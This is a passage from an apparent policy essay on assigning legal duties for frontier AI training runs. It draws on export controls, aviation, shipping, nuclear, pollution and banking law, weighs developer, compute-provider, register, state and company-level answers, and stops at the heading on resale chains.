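In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but did not specify any.

By early December, suppliers or customers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. The halted shipments may be due more to the new licences for those countries than to the control on remote access, so these figures don't isolate the cost of the remote-access control.

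SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train at home and run their finished models abroad. The rule makes no exception for inference, so a large overseas deployment would still need a licence. But inference works better than training does on small groups of chips, so more of it could fit under the threshold.

The rule's treatment of older deployments may cause the most legal trouble. In May, BIS (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that they didn't have to stop operations that otherwise complied with the regulations. Six months later it gave operators with covered customers 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a reasonable complaint if BIS treated its past rentals as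 violations.

### From possession to use

BIS has extended a duty to the use of chips, but the duty still applies only when someone ships or transfers them. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Texas seems to fall outside the rule, because those chips never leave the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer and report some of its training, but would not have banned the rental. The rule would also not cover a data centre whose chips involve no American technology.

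Counting capacity makes the duty easier to carry out. The laws on frontier training count operations, which a cloud company can only estimate from its bills. A data centre operator knows how many chips it has promised a customer before the first job starts, even if it rents them as bare metal and the customer encrypts everything. But capacity is a cruder test, because a company that leaves its chips idle counts the same as one that trains on them day and night.

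BIS also put the duty on suppliers because it has little power over a developer in Beijing, while the data centres that serve that developer want more American chips. This reason doesn't apply to an American lab. An operator that doesn't plan to buy more American chips has less to lose, so BIS has warned that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

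## How other industries divide duties between owner and operator

One company often owns an aircraft, ship, nuclear reactor or chemical plant that another operates. Aviation and nuclear law mostly hold the operator responsible, while American pollution law can also hold the owner responsible. The reasons for these rules depend on what owners and operators in each industry can know and stop, so only some apply to a rented computing cluster.

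### Aviation

In the United States, the party with "operational control" of a flight is responsible for its safety. Federal regulations define the term as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight." The definition would describe a developer if "flight" were replaced with "training run". The National Business Aviation Association's *General Aviation Dry Leasing Guide* (2021) explains that the party in control may hire a management company to do the work but remains responsible for it.

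When an owner leases out an aircraft, operational control usually depends on who supplies the crew. In a wet lease, the owner supplies the aircraft with at least one crew member and normally keeps control. In a dry lease, the customer provides its own crew and takes control. Companies that sell flights to passengers need a certificate, extra pilot training and regular inspections. To avoid these requirements, some owners write a dry lease but quietly supply the pilots as well, which makes a charter flight look like a private one.

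To decide who has operational control of a leased aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looks at what the parties do as well as at the contract, whereas the accountants' lease test depends on contractual rights. In a letter (FAA, 2011), the agency's lawyers warned that if an owner encouraged its lessees to get pilots from the firm that managed its aircraft, this might change who had operational control, whatever the lease intended. For most leases of aircraft above 12,500 pounds, the parties must also state in writing who is responsible for operational control, send the FAA a copy of the lease within 24 hours of signing, and normally give 48 hours' notice of the first flight.

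A similar filing would suit a rented cluster, since a regulator would learn before the first job began who was directing the work. The crew test would not suit one, because a cloud company supplies technicians with almost every cluster it rents out, as if under a wet lease, but their role is closer to that of mechanics than pilots. The engineers who start and stop the jobs are the equivalent of pilots, and they usually work for the lab.

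#### The lessor's protection

Congress first protected aircraft lenders and lessors in 1948, because some state laws could have made them pay for accidents on flights they had no part in. Under the current version, *Limitation of liability* (2020) in the U.S. Code, an owner, a secured lender or a company leasing out an aircraft for at least 30 days is liable for injury or damage only when it has "actual possession or operational control" of the aircraft.

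A New Mexico court applied the federal liability protection for aircraft owners to someone who had agreed to sell an aircraft but was still its registered owner. During a fuel stop on the delivery flight, one of the people flying it started the engine by turning the propeller by hand and lost control of the aircraft, which hit another one. The owner had approved the flight, but the court ruled that permission to fly was not operational control (Antonecchia, 2025, *Court Invokes Federal Statute Protecting Aircraft Owners from Certain Liabilities*). Some courts had refused to apply the protection to claims over people on board until Congress settled the matter in 2018.

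If the aircraft statute were copied word for word for chips, it would protect the entity that owns Anthropic's racks, because Fluidstack houses them, but not SpaceX at Colossus 1, because SpaceX keeps possession of the machines it rents out. An aircraft leaves with the customer, so Congress had no reason to consider a lessor that keeps the machine in its own building for the whole lease.

An aircraft lessor also can't ground a plane from afar. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, foreign lessors demanded aircraft back from Russian airlines and didn't get them. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), a High Court of England and Wales judgment, concerned 147 of these aircraft and some engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion. The judge ruled that the lessors had lost them on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export. The war-risk insurers have since won permission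 to appeal, partly on whether the aircraft are a total loss, according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd* (2026).

A cloud company might never recover its chips from a hostile country either, but it could lock the customer's accounts within minutes. It therefore has a weaker case for a lessor's protection than an investment vehicle that owns the chips but can't log in to them.

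When an airline leases an aircraft, the airline must carry the accident insurance, not the lessor that owns the plane. Under *Aircraft Accident Liability Insurance* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a large airline needs at least $20 million in coverage per accident for people and property outside the aircraft, plus $300,000 per seat for 75% of its passenger seats. That comes to $60.5 million for a 180-seat aircraft. The policy can't exclude accidents in which the airline broke a safety rule. Insurers can price this coverage because they have decades of accident records, but they have little comparable experience of harm from frontier models.

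### Shipping

A ship's owner can hand over full control through a bareboat charter, in which the customer supplies the crew and maintenance and the law treats the customer much like an owner until the contract ends. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Guzman v. Pichirilo* (1962), a dock worker hurt by a falling boom sued the ship's owner, who argued that the worker's employer had chartered the ship this way. The Court held that an owner making this claim must prove that it gave up "possession, command, and navigation" completely. The owner lost after the captain testified that the owner employed him.

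In the Fifth Circuit case *Torch, Inc. v. Alesich* (1998), a vessel belonged to a company with no other assets, much like the special-purpose companies that own Anthropic's chips. Torch, a pipe-laying firm, rented the vessel for $165 a day and crewed, repaired and insured it. After workers ruptured a gas line and one drowned in the resulting fire, the court held that the owner had given up control and owed nothing beyond the vessel, but an owner can still be liable if the ship was unseaworthy when the rental began. A chip owner could similarly have a duty to hand over machines with secure, up-to-date firmware, though an owner without staff would have to pay someone to check them.

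Cloud reservations look more like time charters, in which the customer buys a ship's carrying capacity for a period and the owner's crew keeps operating the ship. The Fifth Circuit declined in 2022 to treat such a customer as the owner, according to HFW's *Attempt to Broaden Time Charterers Tort Duties to Third Parties* (2022). The comparison fails because collisions come from how the crew steers the ship, while the danger in a training run comes from the job the customer chose. Applying the ruling literally to a cluster would make the cloud company answer for the lab's training run.

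#### Whoever took over operation

The *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993), from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, puts safety duties on "the Company", meaning the owner or another organisation, such as a manager or bareboat charterer, that has taken over the ship's operation and agreed to all the duties in the Code. If the owner isn't the operator, the owner must report the operator's name to the ship's flag state. The operator needs a certificate of compliance and must appoint someone on shore with direct access to its top management.

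In shipping, the owner is responsible until someone else accepts the duties, so someone is always responsible. A cluster's owner could likewise be responsible for it until a developer accepted the duties and the owner reported the developer's name. But a ship has one operator at a time, while a cluster can have several. SpaceX and Anthropic both train or run models at Colossus II, and a cloud company can move machines between customers in an afternoon. A developer would therefore have to accept responsibility for a training run rather than for a whole building.

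The case of the container ship *Dali* shows a weakness in how shipping law separates operating duties from financial liability. In March 2024 the ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. Its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, invoked an 1851 law that limits a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident, about $43.7 million. Maryland objected that Synergy wasn't an owner, but a judge let Synergy continue with its claim for the time being, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. According to Squire Patton Boggs, it was still unsettled whether Synergy had enough "dominion and control" over the ship to count as an owner.

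The Dali's owner and operator settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, more than fifty times the liability cap based on the ship's value (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). After most of the other claims settled too, the judge postponed the trial indefinitely (The Maritime Executive, *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle*, 2026). A similar cap for clusters would make little sense because old accelerators lose most of their value, and their value is unrelated to the harm that a model trained on them could do.

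Oil tankers are an exception to the preference for placing duties on operators. Under an international convention revised in 1992, the registered owner is liable for oil spills and must insure against them, and victims generally can't sue the manager or charterer. Victims can find the owner in a public register, but no such register exists for accelerators.

### Nuclear power

The Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, makes a nuclear plant's operator liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault. Victims can't sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts, a rule lawyers call channelling. The operator is whoever the public authority has designated, so nobody has to argue after an accident about who was in control. The operator must also carry insurance or another financial guarantee.

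Reactor suppliers wanted to be exempt from liability for nuclear accidents because one accident could cost them far more than they had earned from a reactor. Insurers could offer only limited cover for such accidents, and they would have had to divide it among many policies if every supplier had needed its own. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 leaves suppliers legally liable but makes the operator's insurance cover them, which has a similar effect. In 2010 India gave operators a right to recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor companies largely stayed away.

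Channelling liability to the operator gives suppliers less reason to prevent accidents, and the operator may be unable to pay. Japan's law made the utility TEPCO solely liable for the 2011 Fukushima disaster, although General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi had supplied the reactors. TEPCO had 120 billion yen of cover for the plant but owed trillions in compensation, so it needed government financing.

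Cloud companies and chip designers would probably welcome channelling for similar reasons. Choosing the responsible party in advance would also settle who is liable when two companies share a run. But, as with the EU's security duty, Anthropic alone would pay for a theft that SpaceX's guards failed to prevent, and SpaceX would have less reason to hire better guards. A regulator could reduce this problem by making the developer solely liable for what its model does, while keeping a separate security duty on the company with custody. Choosing the responsible party would still be harder for a training run than for a reactor, which stays in one place under one licence, because a developer can spread a run across several clouds.

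### Pollution

The Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites, makes many more parties liable. The government can charge the cost to a site's current owner and operator, to whoever owned or ran it when the dumping took place, and to companies that sent or transported the waste. It doesn't have to prove negligence, and it can often recover the full cost from one of them. Dumpers had often gone bankrupt by the time anyone found the waste, so a law that covered only them would have left taxpayers with the bill.

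The US Superfund law defines an operator only as someone "operating" a facility. The Supreme Court clarified the term in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, text on FindLaw). CPC International, later called Bestfoods, had owned a subsidiary that polluted a chemical plant in Michigan, and the government wanted CPC to pay for the clean-up. The Court held that an operator must manage or direct work specifically related to the pollution, or decisions about complying with environmental rules, so even a saboteur who sneaked in at night to release poison would count as an operator.

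Owning the subsidiary and appointing its directors did not make CPC an operator of the plant. It would have been an operator if its own staff had run the plant's waste handling, and there was some evidence that one CPC official had done so. The Court therefore sent the case back to the lower courts.

This is probably the most useful test for computing, because it depends only on control over the source of the danger. In a training run, that means decisions about what to train, at what scale and with which safety tests. Replacing broken servers would not count. A parent company wouldn't be responsible for its laboratory's models just because it owned the laboratory, but it would be if its own managers directed the training.

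The test also limits the responsibility of governments that control supply. In *PPG Industries v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court applied it to the US government's wartime control of chromium production and held that the government was not an operator (Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing*, 2020). By the same reasoning, an export licence would not make the Commerce Department an operator of a Gulf data centre.

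The reason for making landowners pay to clean up pollution applies less well to chips. Pollution stays in the ground, so a buyer can test the soil and adjust the price. Once a developer has erased its files, accelerators hold no trace of the models trained on them, so the next owner has nothing to inspect or clean up.

Superfund also exempts lenders that hold title or a mortgage only as security and take no part in management. In 1990 a court suggested that a lender might be liable if it could influence how its borrower handled waste. This alarmed lenders, and in 1996 Congress specified that an unused power to influence a borrower doesn't count as taking part in management. A lender may foreclose and keep the business running without losing the exemption, provided it tries to sell at the earliest reasonable opportunity.

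If it applied to clusters, the exemption would protect the lenders that financed Anthropic's chips and the lender that kept the lab as a tenant in the hypothetical foreclosure. A lender that seized the chips and chose the next training job would lose the protection. The rule also gives lenders a reason not to ask questions, because asking them increases the risk of seeming to manage the borrower.

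Superfund is also slow to settle who is liable. The dumping in Michigan began in 1957 or soon after, the government sued in 1989, and nine years later the courts still hadn't decided whether CPC was liable. That delay may be acceptable when the aim is to recover clean-up money, but it would not help an official who needed to know immediately who could stop a training run.

### Bank customer checks

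Banks, like compute providers, are intermediaries. American banks must verify their customers' identities, find out who owns a quarter or more of a company that opens an account, and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. They must also report a customer's cash transactions when these total more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report and forbids banks to warn those customers.

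Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud companies borrows the identity checks used in banking. Protection from lawsuits would be as important to a cloud company as it is to a bank, because reporting a lab might otherwise breach the company's contract. A ban on splitting, like the one for bank transactions, would help against a lab that divided a training run between clouds to stay below a threshold. Prosecutors would have to prove that this was the lab's purpose, because labs also have ordinary reasons for using several suppliers.

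A bank has much better evidence than a cloud company because it sees the amount of every payment and often the recipient, while a cloud company may see only chip-hours. But because banks and other financial firms have a broad duty to report suspicious activity, they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually. Compute providers could avoid that problem by checking only their largest customers.

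| Field | Who is responsible | Test | Main exemption | Who must insure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | The party with operational control | Who actually starts, conducts or ends the flight | Owners, lenders and lessors without possession or operational control | The airline |
| Ship safety | The owner, or whoever took over operation | Who accepted the duties | The owner, once another company has accepted them | The safety code has no insurance duty; for oil spills, the registered owner |
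| Nuclear power (Paris Convention) | The plant's operator alone | Designation by a public authority | Suppliers and builders | The operator |
| American pollution law | Owners, operators, and companies that sent or transported the waste | Ownership of the site, or direction of work related to the waste | Lenders that take no part in management | No general duty at most sites |
| American banking | The bank, for checking and reporting | Who holds the customer's account | Banks that report a customer, from that customer's lawsuits | Nobody, for these checks |

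## Which party should answer for a training run

Other industries put the duty on a party that can know about a danger, prevent it or pay for the harm. With a training run, those can be different parties.

### Five tests for a responsible party

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold someone liable who didn't commit the misconduct but might have been able to prevent it, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. Most parties to a training run are in a similar position, because only the developer decides what to train. Five tests help in judging them:

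- whether the party knows how large the run is and what the model can do, or could find out cheaply
- whether it can prevent harm, by making the model safer or stopping the run for good
- whether it can pay fines and compensation
- whether an official can identify it before the run is over
- whether the regulator's country can enforce a duty against it.

A party's knowledge and power matter most when a rule aims to prevent harm, and its money matters most when the rule aims to compensate victims. A cloud company may be far richer than the start-up it supplies, but if it had to pay for harm done by models it can't examine, it would mostly raise its prices or buy insurance.

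| Party | Knowledge of the run | Power to prevent harm | Ability to pay | Identification | Reach of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best of all | Can change, test or stop the run on any cluster | Good for large labs, poor for some start-ups | Easy, unless it hides behind other companies | Good at home, poor abroad |
| Compute provider | Rough size, but not purpose | Can stop the run on its own machines | Usually good | Easy | Good if it wants more American chips |
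| Chip-owning vehicle | Knows who leases the chips | Only through the lease | Little beyond the chips | Hard without a register | Depends on where investors set it up |
| Host state | Can inspect the site | Can shut the site | Good, but hard to compel | Obvious | Only by treaty or pressure |
| Developer's whole corporate group | As good as the developer's | Also controls budgets and staff | Best of all | Easy from its accounts | Good at home, poor abroad |

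### Answer 1: the developer alone

All the frontier AI laws now in force give this answer. BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, took a similar view of reporting when the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for American cloud companies. BSA argued in its *Comments on Department of Commerce Request for Comments on Proposed Rule* (2024) that any duty to report training should fall directly on the customer. The case has three premises.

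1. Only the developer knows what it is training.
2. Only the developer can make the model safer.
3. Regulators can find out what they need from the developer.

Nobody, including the developer, can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Someone could object to the first premise on these grounds. But the developer can test the model during the run, and no other party can do so without its help.

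The second premise is nearly true by definition, since the developer chooses the data, the training method and the safety tests. But a developer may have the power to prevent harm and not use it. ARI, an American advocacy group, claims that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. If so, that is a reason for stricter duties on developers, but it doesn't show that anyone else could prevent the harm.

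The third premise is the weak one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States under the 2023 executive order and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. It found no independent technical check in any of them on whether the figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every run. Auditors could test the figures in a developer's records, as supporters of the developer-only answer can reply, but they may never learn of a run the developer left out without a source outside the company.

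### Answer 2: the compute provider as a second line

Heim and colleagues proposed the four roles for compute providers as a complement to developers' duties. Shortly before the 2023 executive order, the newsletter Interconnected made a more practical case for having cloud companies check their customers. It argued that the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies that matter for AI, and that most of the big ones already handle strict compliance rules because they serve banks. It also said that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted such checks.

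The argument needs four premises, and comments on the 2024 proposal attacked all but the last.

1. Providers have information that regulators need.
2. They can lawfully hand it over without harming privacy.
3. The checks will catch the customers who matter.
4. It is safe to give private companies this role.

#### Do providers have the information?

The proposal would have made providers report a foreign customer's training and cybersecurity practices, including any theft of model weights. Eleven trade associations replied in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that providers don't readily have this information. The US-China Business Council's *Comment on BIS IaaS KYC Rules* (2024) added that customers store very sensitive data with providers and wouldn't do so if providers could look at it.

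These objections are right about training practices but not about chip-hours, which appear on every bill. The two sides disagree little about the largest customers, as BSA's own fallback proposal shows. Foreign customers would report to the government when they used a large, fixed amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, and the provider would only check that they had filed the report.

A lab could escape the cloud provider's check by splitting its training between two clouds. Lowering the trigger for that check to 10^25 operations would catch most splits, and the developer's other duties could still begin at 10^26.

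#### Is the reporting lawful, and does it harm privacy?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, raised a conflict between the proposed reports and the Stored Communications Act in its *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024). With narrow exceptions, the Act forbids companies that sell computing or storage to the public to give customers' records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Those records include the names, addresses and payment details in the proposed reports. BSA raised the same conflict.

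This objection is strong against a rule that a department issues by itself, but weaker against a statute, because Congress can write a new exception into the Act. The Act already has an exception for consent. CDT thought that exception didn't apply to the proposal, but a law that required the developer to authorise its suppliers' reports might avoid the conflict.

The broader privacy objection concerns ordinary customers. Providers would have had to keep identifying details, including records of each login, for two years after a foreign customer's account closed. CDT warned that many would also keep copies of Americans' passports to prove they had checked them, which could endanger journalists and dissidents. The Global Network Initiative's *Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* predicted that governments would demand the stored data and hackers would try to steal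 it. *Comments to Commerce Rule for IaaS Providers* (2024), from the computer and communications trade association CCIA, pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them.

A size threshold, like the one Heim and colleagues propose, addresses most of this. The 2024 proposal had no size threshold for its identity checks. Its reporting duty covered models with "potential capabilities" that could help with cyberattacks, a category that CDT thought might include almost any large model.

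#### Will the checks catch anyone?

CCIA argued that malicious customers would use stolen identities or disguise their internet addresses. That seems likely for a hacker who needs a few servers for a week, but much less likely for a customer spending $200 million on a frontier run, since the provider will want to know who will pay. A large customer would more plausibly use a shell company. Interconnected suggested that any unknown customer that suddenly starts using AI chips should trigger a report. This would be workable if the rule had a minimum size.

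BSA, CCIA and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation also expected the rules to hurt American providers abroad. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) called the proposal ineffective and bad for competitiveness. Small customers can easily move to a foreign cloud, but a frontier developer has fewer alternatives because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

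#### Should private companies have this power?

*The New Gatekeepers*, a law article about companies that must police other companies, warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority." SpaceX, for example, competes with Anthropic, and a broad duty to cut off unsafe customers would give it a pretext to take back the machines Anthropic uses. Compliance work also favours the largest cloud providers over new ones, according to Interconnected.

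A lawmaker could address the first concern by requiring the provider to keep records and report, and leaving any decision to cut off a customer to a regulator whose orders a court can review. This would be somewhat slower because the regulator would need time to decide, though the provider could still act within minutes of an order.

### Answer 3: the owner or the site, through a register

A registry of large clusters would record where the chips are and who has them. It is the most common tool in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds a chip location registry in seven, reporting of compute use in five, and customer checks by providers in only two.

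The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the strictest detailed requirements. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site and submit a list of its chips' locations, types and numbers. It would have to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The chips could remain privately owned.

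The premises behind a register are these.

1. Governments can find and count large clusters.
2. Knowing where the chips are helps to control what developers train on them.
3. The owner or the site is the right party to file the entry.

#### Finding the clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. Larger sites need cooling towers, which look odd on a small building, while a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

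How much this matters depends on the size of run the law is meant to catch. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, at half its peak 16-bit speed, would need about 23 days for 10^25 operations but nearly eight months for 10^26. A register could therefore support the American thresholds fairly well and the EU's less well. It would give only weak support to the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, which would ban runs above 10^24. They accept that their limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce, and also rely on whistleblowers, sales records and surprise inspections.

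The cut-off also determines how much work the register creates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests registering any data centre that uses more than one megawatt (about 1,000 H100s) and estimates that governments could set this up in under a year. Thousands or tens of thousands of data centres are that large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

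#### What a register leaves out

A register shows which sites could host a frontier training run, but not whether one is taking place. Scher and colleagues would separately require anyone planning a run above 10^22 operations to submit the run's code, data and estimated size, and to get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before starting.

A public register would also give an enemy a list of targets, and Iran has already struck data centres in the Gulf. Governments could reduce this risk by exchanging the information confidentially. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the 1991 START treaty, but kept the agreement on coordinates classified.

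#### Who should file

Chip owners and site operators have different information. An inspector who knows only that Microsoft owns a chip doesn't know which site to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of individual sites covers only 15% of the chips. The catalogue is meant to cover only the largest sites, so a fuller search would find more.

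The party with custody is the better choice to report location and quantity, because it can count the racks and always has staff. If the owner also reports its purchases, officials can look for chips that only one party reported.

### Answer 4: the state that hosts or supplies the chips

Scher and colleagues would also make the state answerable. Each member would promise not to carry out prohibited runs or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes controlling the supply of chips, so that only companies that submit to oversight should be able to accumulate the newest chips in the quantities that frontier training needs.

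The case for holding states responsible has three premises.

1. Only a state can compel everyone on its territory.
2. States that supply chips can make others accept oversight.
3. States can check on one another.

The objection to the first premise is that a state may not want to use its power. A government that hosts a cluster, owns its builder and invests in its main user would be regulating its own business. Supporters can reply that a treaty is meant for this situation, because it gives other states a right to complain and inspect. The state would then pass the duty on through its own law, as the United States did with a 1998 act that bound American companies to the chemical weapons treaty.

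Supplier states have real influence, but it shrinks once the chips have arrived or the supplier relaxes its licensing, as the United States has done for G42. A supplier can strengthen its position by selling in stages, though it can't do much about a buyer that already has all the chips it needs.

The third premise is the most disputed. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that verification makes enforcing controls on frontier AI fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on dual-use technology. Scher and colleagues reply that large training runs still need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that a few companies dominate their production. Their proposal would let American and Chinese inspectors check independently, so neither country would have to trust the other or a joint agency.

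Their reply works better for new chips than for the millions already in use. They also concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility, but a treaty would also need to specify what happens after someone detects a violation.

### Answer 5: the whole company, whatever compute it uses

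Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies rather than depend on the features of particular models. They suggest, for example, covering anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. The company would then answer for how it trains, tests, guards and uses all its models. Banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind, which suit industries whose products change quickly. A covered developer might have to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had discovered, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model.

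Their argument has three main premises.

1. Training compute is a poor and worsening guide to which models are dangerous.
2. Many of the risks don't come from any one model.
3. Companies are easier to identify than dangerous models.

#### Is compute a poor guide?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The total number of operations is also hard to define. Suppose a finished model needed 9 × 10^25 operations, but crashes forced the developer to repeat 2 × 10^25 of them. The run exceeds the 10^26 threshold only if the repeated work counts. Similar questions arise over failed experiments and the computing used to produce training data.

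*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends compute as a measure, though not as the only one. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and data centre operators may be able to check it. Outsiders can't see a developer's research spending in the same way, although auditors examine its accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that imperfect measures such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct measures of capability.

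#### Do the risks belong to the company?

Rules about a particular model would not cover a developer that fails to protect a valuable training method, hires a saboteur or quietly abolishes its own safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about the risks of a company combining several models that are each below the threshold.

The law could still use compute to decide whom to cover. It could regulate any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and apply to everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, although they think it would keep some of the faults of a compute threshold. The existing American laws already go some way towards it by requiring large developers to have risk frameworks.

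#### Is the company easy to identify?

A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with this and can disregard a sham subsidiary or add together companies under common control. They add that a bad-faith split would be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Their answer doesn't fully cover two independent labs that each spend $600 million on a joint model, because neither controls the other.

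*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that small developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can produce very influential models. A company-level threshold may miss them. But Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 3 × 10^24 operations, below both the European and the American compute thresholds, so those thresholds would have missed it too.

The gap is clearer for a medium-sized lab. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a company with $900 million could pay for four runs of 10^26 operations and stay under the billion-dollar limit. A revenue limit, such as the $500 million one in the Great American AI Act described in a news report on ArcaMax, would leave a larger gap because it exempts well-funded labs with no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their scheme may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the frontier, and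 say they don't have a very good answer for that case.

The legal website Lawfare describes a newer form of the idea, a self-regulatory body that all frontier AI developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and a company could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The main objections are that the industry might capture the body or that its rules might stifle the industry.

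### Dividing the duties

These answers compete only if one party must carry every duty. Three duties matter for a frontier run, and each suits a different arrangement.

The developer should answer for the model's safety, which means testing the model, reducing its dangers and deciding whether to release it. No other party can do this work, but a parent company that directs the training should also answer for it.

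Both the developer and whoever has custody of the weights must keep them secure. Heim and colleagues wrote that compute providers and AI companies share this responsibility, since a provider's protections can fail if the developer is careless. The developer's part includes controlling who has passwords and encrypting its stored files.

Reporting works better when several parties report on the same training run. The developer can report the run's purpose and number of operations, the compute provider can report the customer's name and the chip-hours used, and the data center operator can report the site's capacity. A false report would then have to be consistent with the other two to go unnoticed.

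#### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

The usual objection to shared responsibility, that each party leaves the work to the others and blames them afterwards, is a good one when several parties have the same vague duty. Suppose a law told both SpaceX and Anthropic to "ensure the security" of models at Colossus II, and a thief copied weights from the chips' memory. SpaceX could blame Anthropic for not using chips that encrypt data in use, and Anthropic could blame SpaceX for not keeping the thief out.

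The objection is weaker when each party has its own task. An investigator could check whether SpaceX had locked the doors and whether Anthropic had turned on the encryption, and a failure by one would not excuse the other. Some tasks will still be assigned to neither, so the law needs to make one party responsible for them by default. The developer is the natural candidate because it chose the site and can refuse to train there.

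American law already divides responsibility this way in other fields. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that large companies cannot avoid liability by outsourcing work or creating subsidiaries, contrary to common belief. In environmental, employment and consumer law, among others, they must police the companies they deal with and are liable if they don't. This shows that such duties can coexist with those of the company that does the work, but it is weaker evidence that they would prevent harm from AI, where the supplier often understands the danger less well than its customer.

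### Four difficult cases

| Case | Developer alone | Compute provider | Owner or site | State | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle that owns Anthropic's chips | Anthropic | Fluidstack | Fluidstack for the site, the vehicle for the purchase | United States | Anthropic |
| Colossus II | SpaceX and Anthropic, each for its own runs | SpaceX, including for its own laboratory | SpaceX | United States | SpaceX and Anthropic separately |
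| CoreWeave to Google to OpenAI | OpenAI | Google, with information from CoreWeave | CoreWeave | United States, if the site is there | OpenAI |
| State-backed campus in the Gulf | The lab, if the regulator can reach it | The cloud company that runs the cluster | The state-owned company | Host state and United States | The lab, or the state's own company |

#### The chip-owning vehicle

The five answers nearly agree here. None would require the vehicle to do more than report its purchases and name its lessee. Rules against splitting up a company wouldn't cover the vehicle, because it belongs to outside investors rather than Anthropic. They don't need to cover it, because the rent Anthropic pays for research computing would count towards Anthropic's own spending.

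#### The shared site

A register's entry for Colossus II would need to list each tenant and its number of chips. SpaceX could report Anthropic's number, but a regulator would need its own inspector or meter to check on SpaceX's laboratory.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, the rent Anthropic pays for research computing would count towards the billion dollars, but the rent it pays for computing to answer customers probably wouldn't. Anthropic would easily pass the test anyway.

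#### The resale chain

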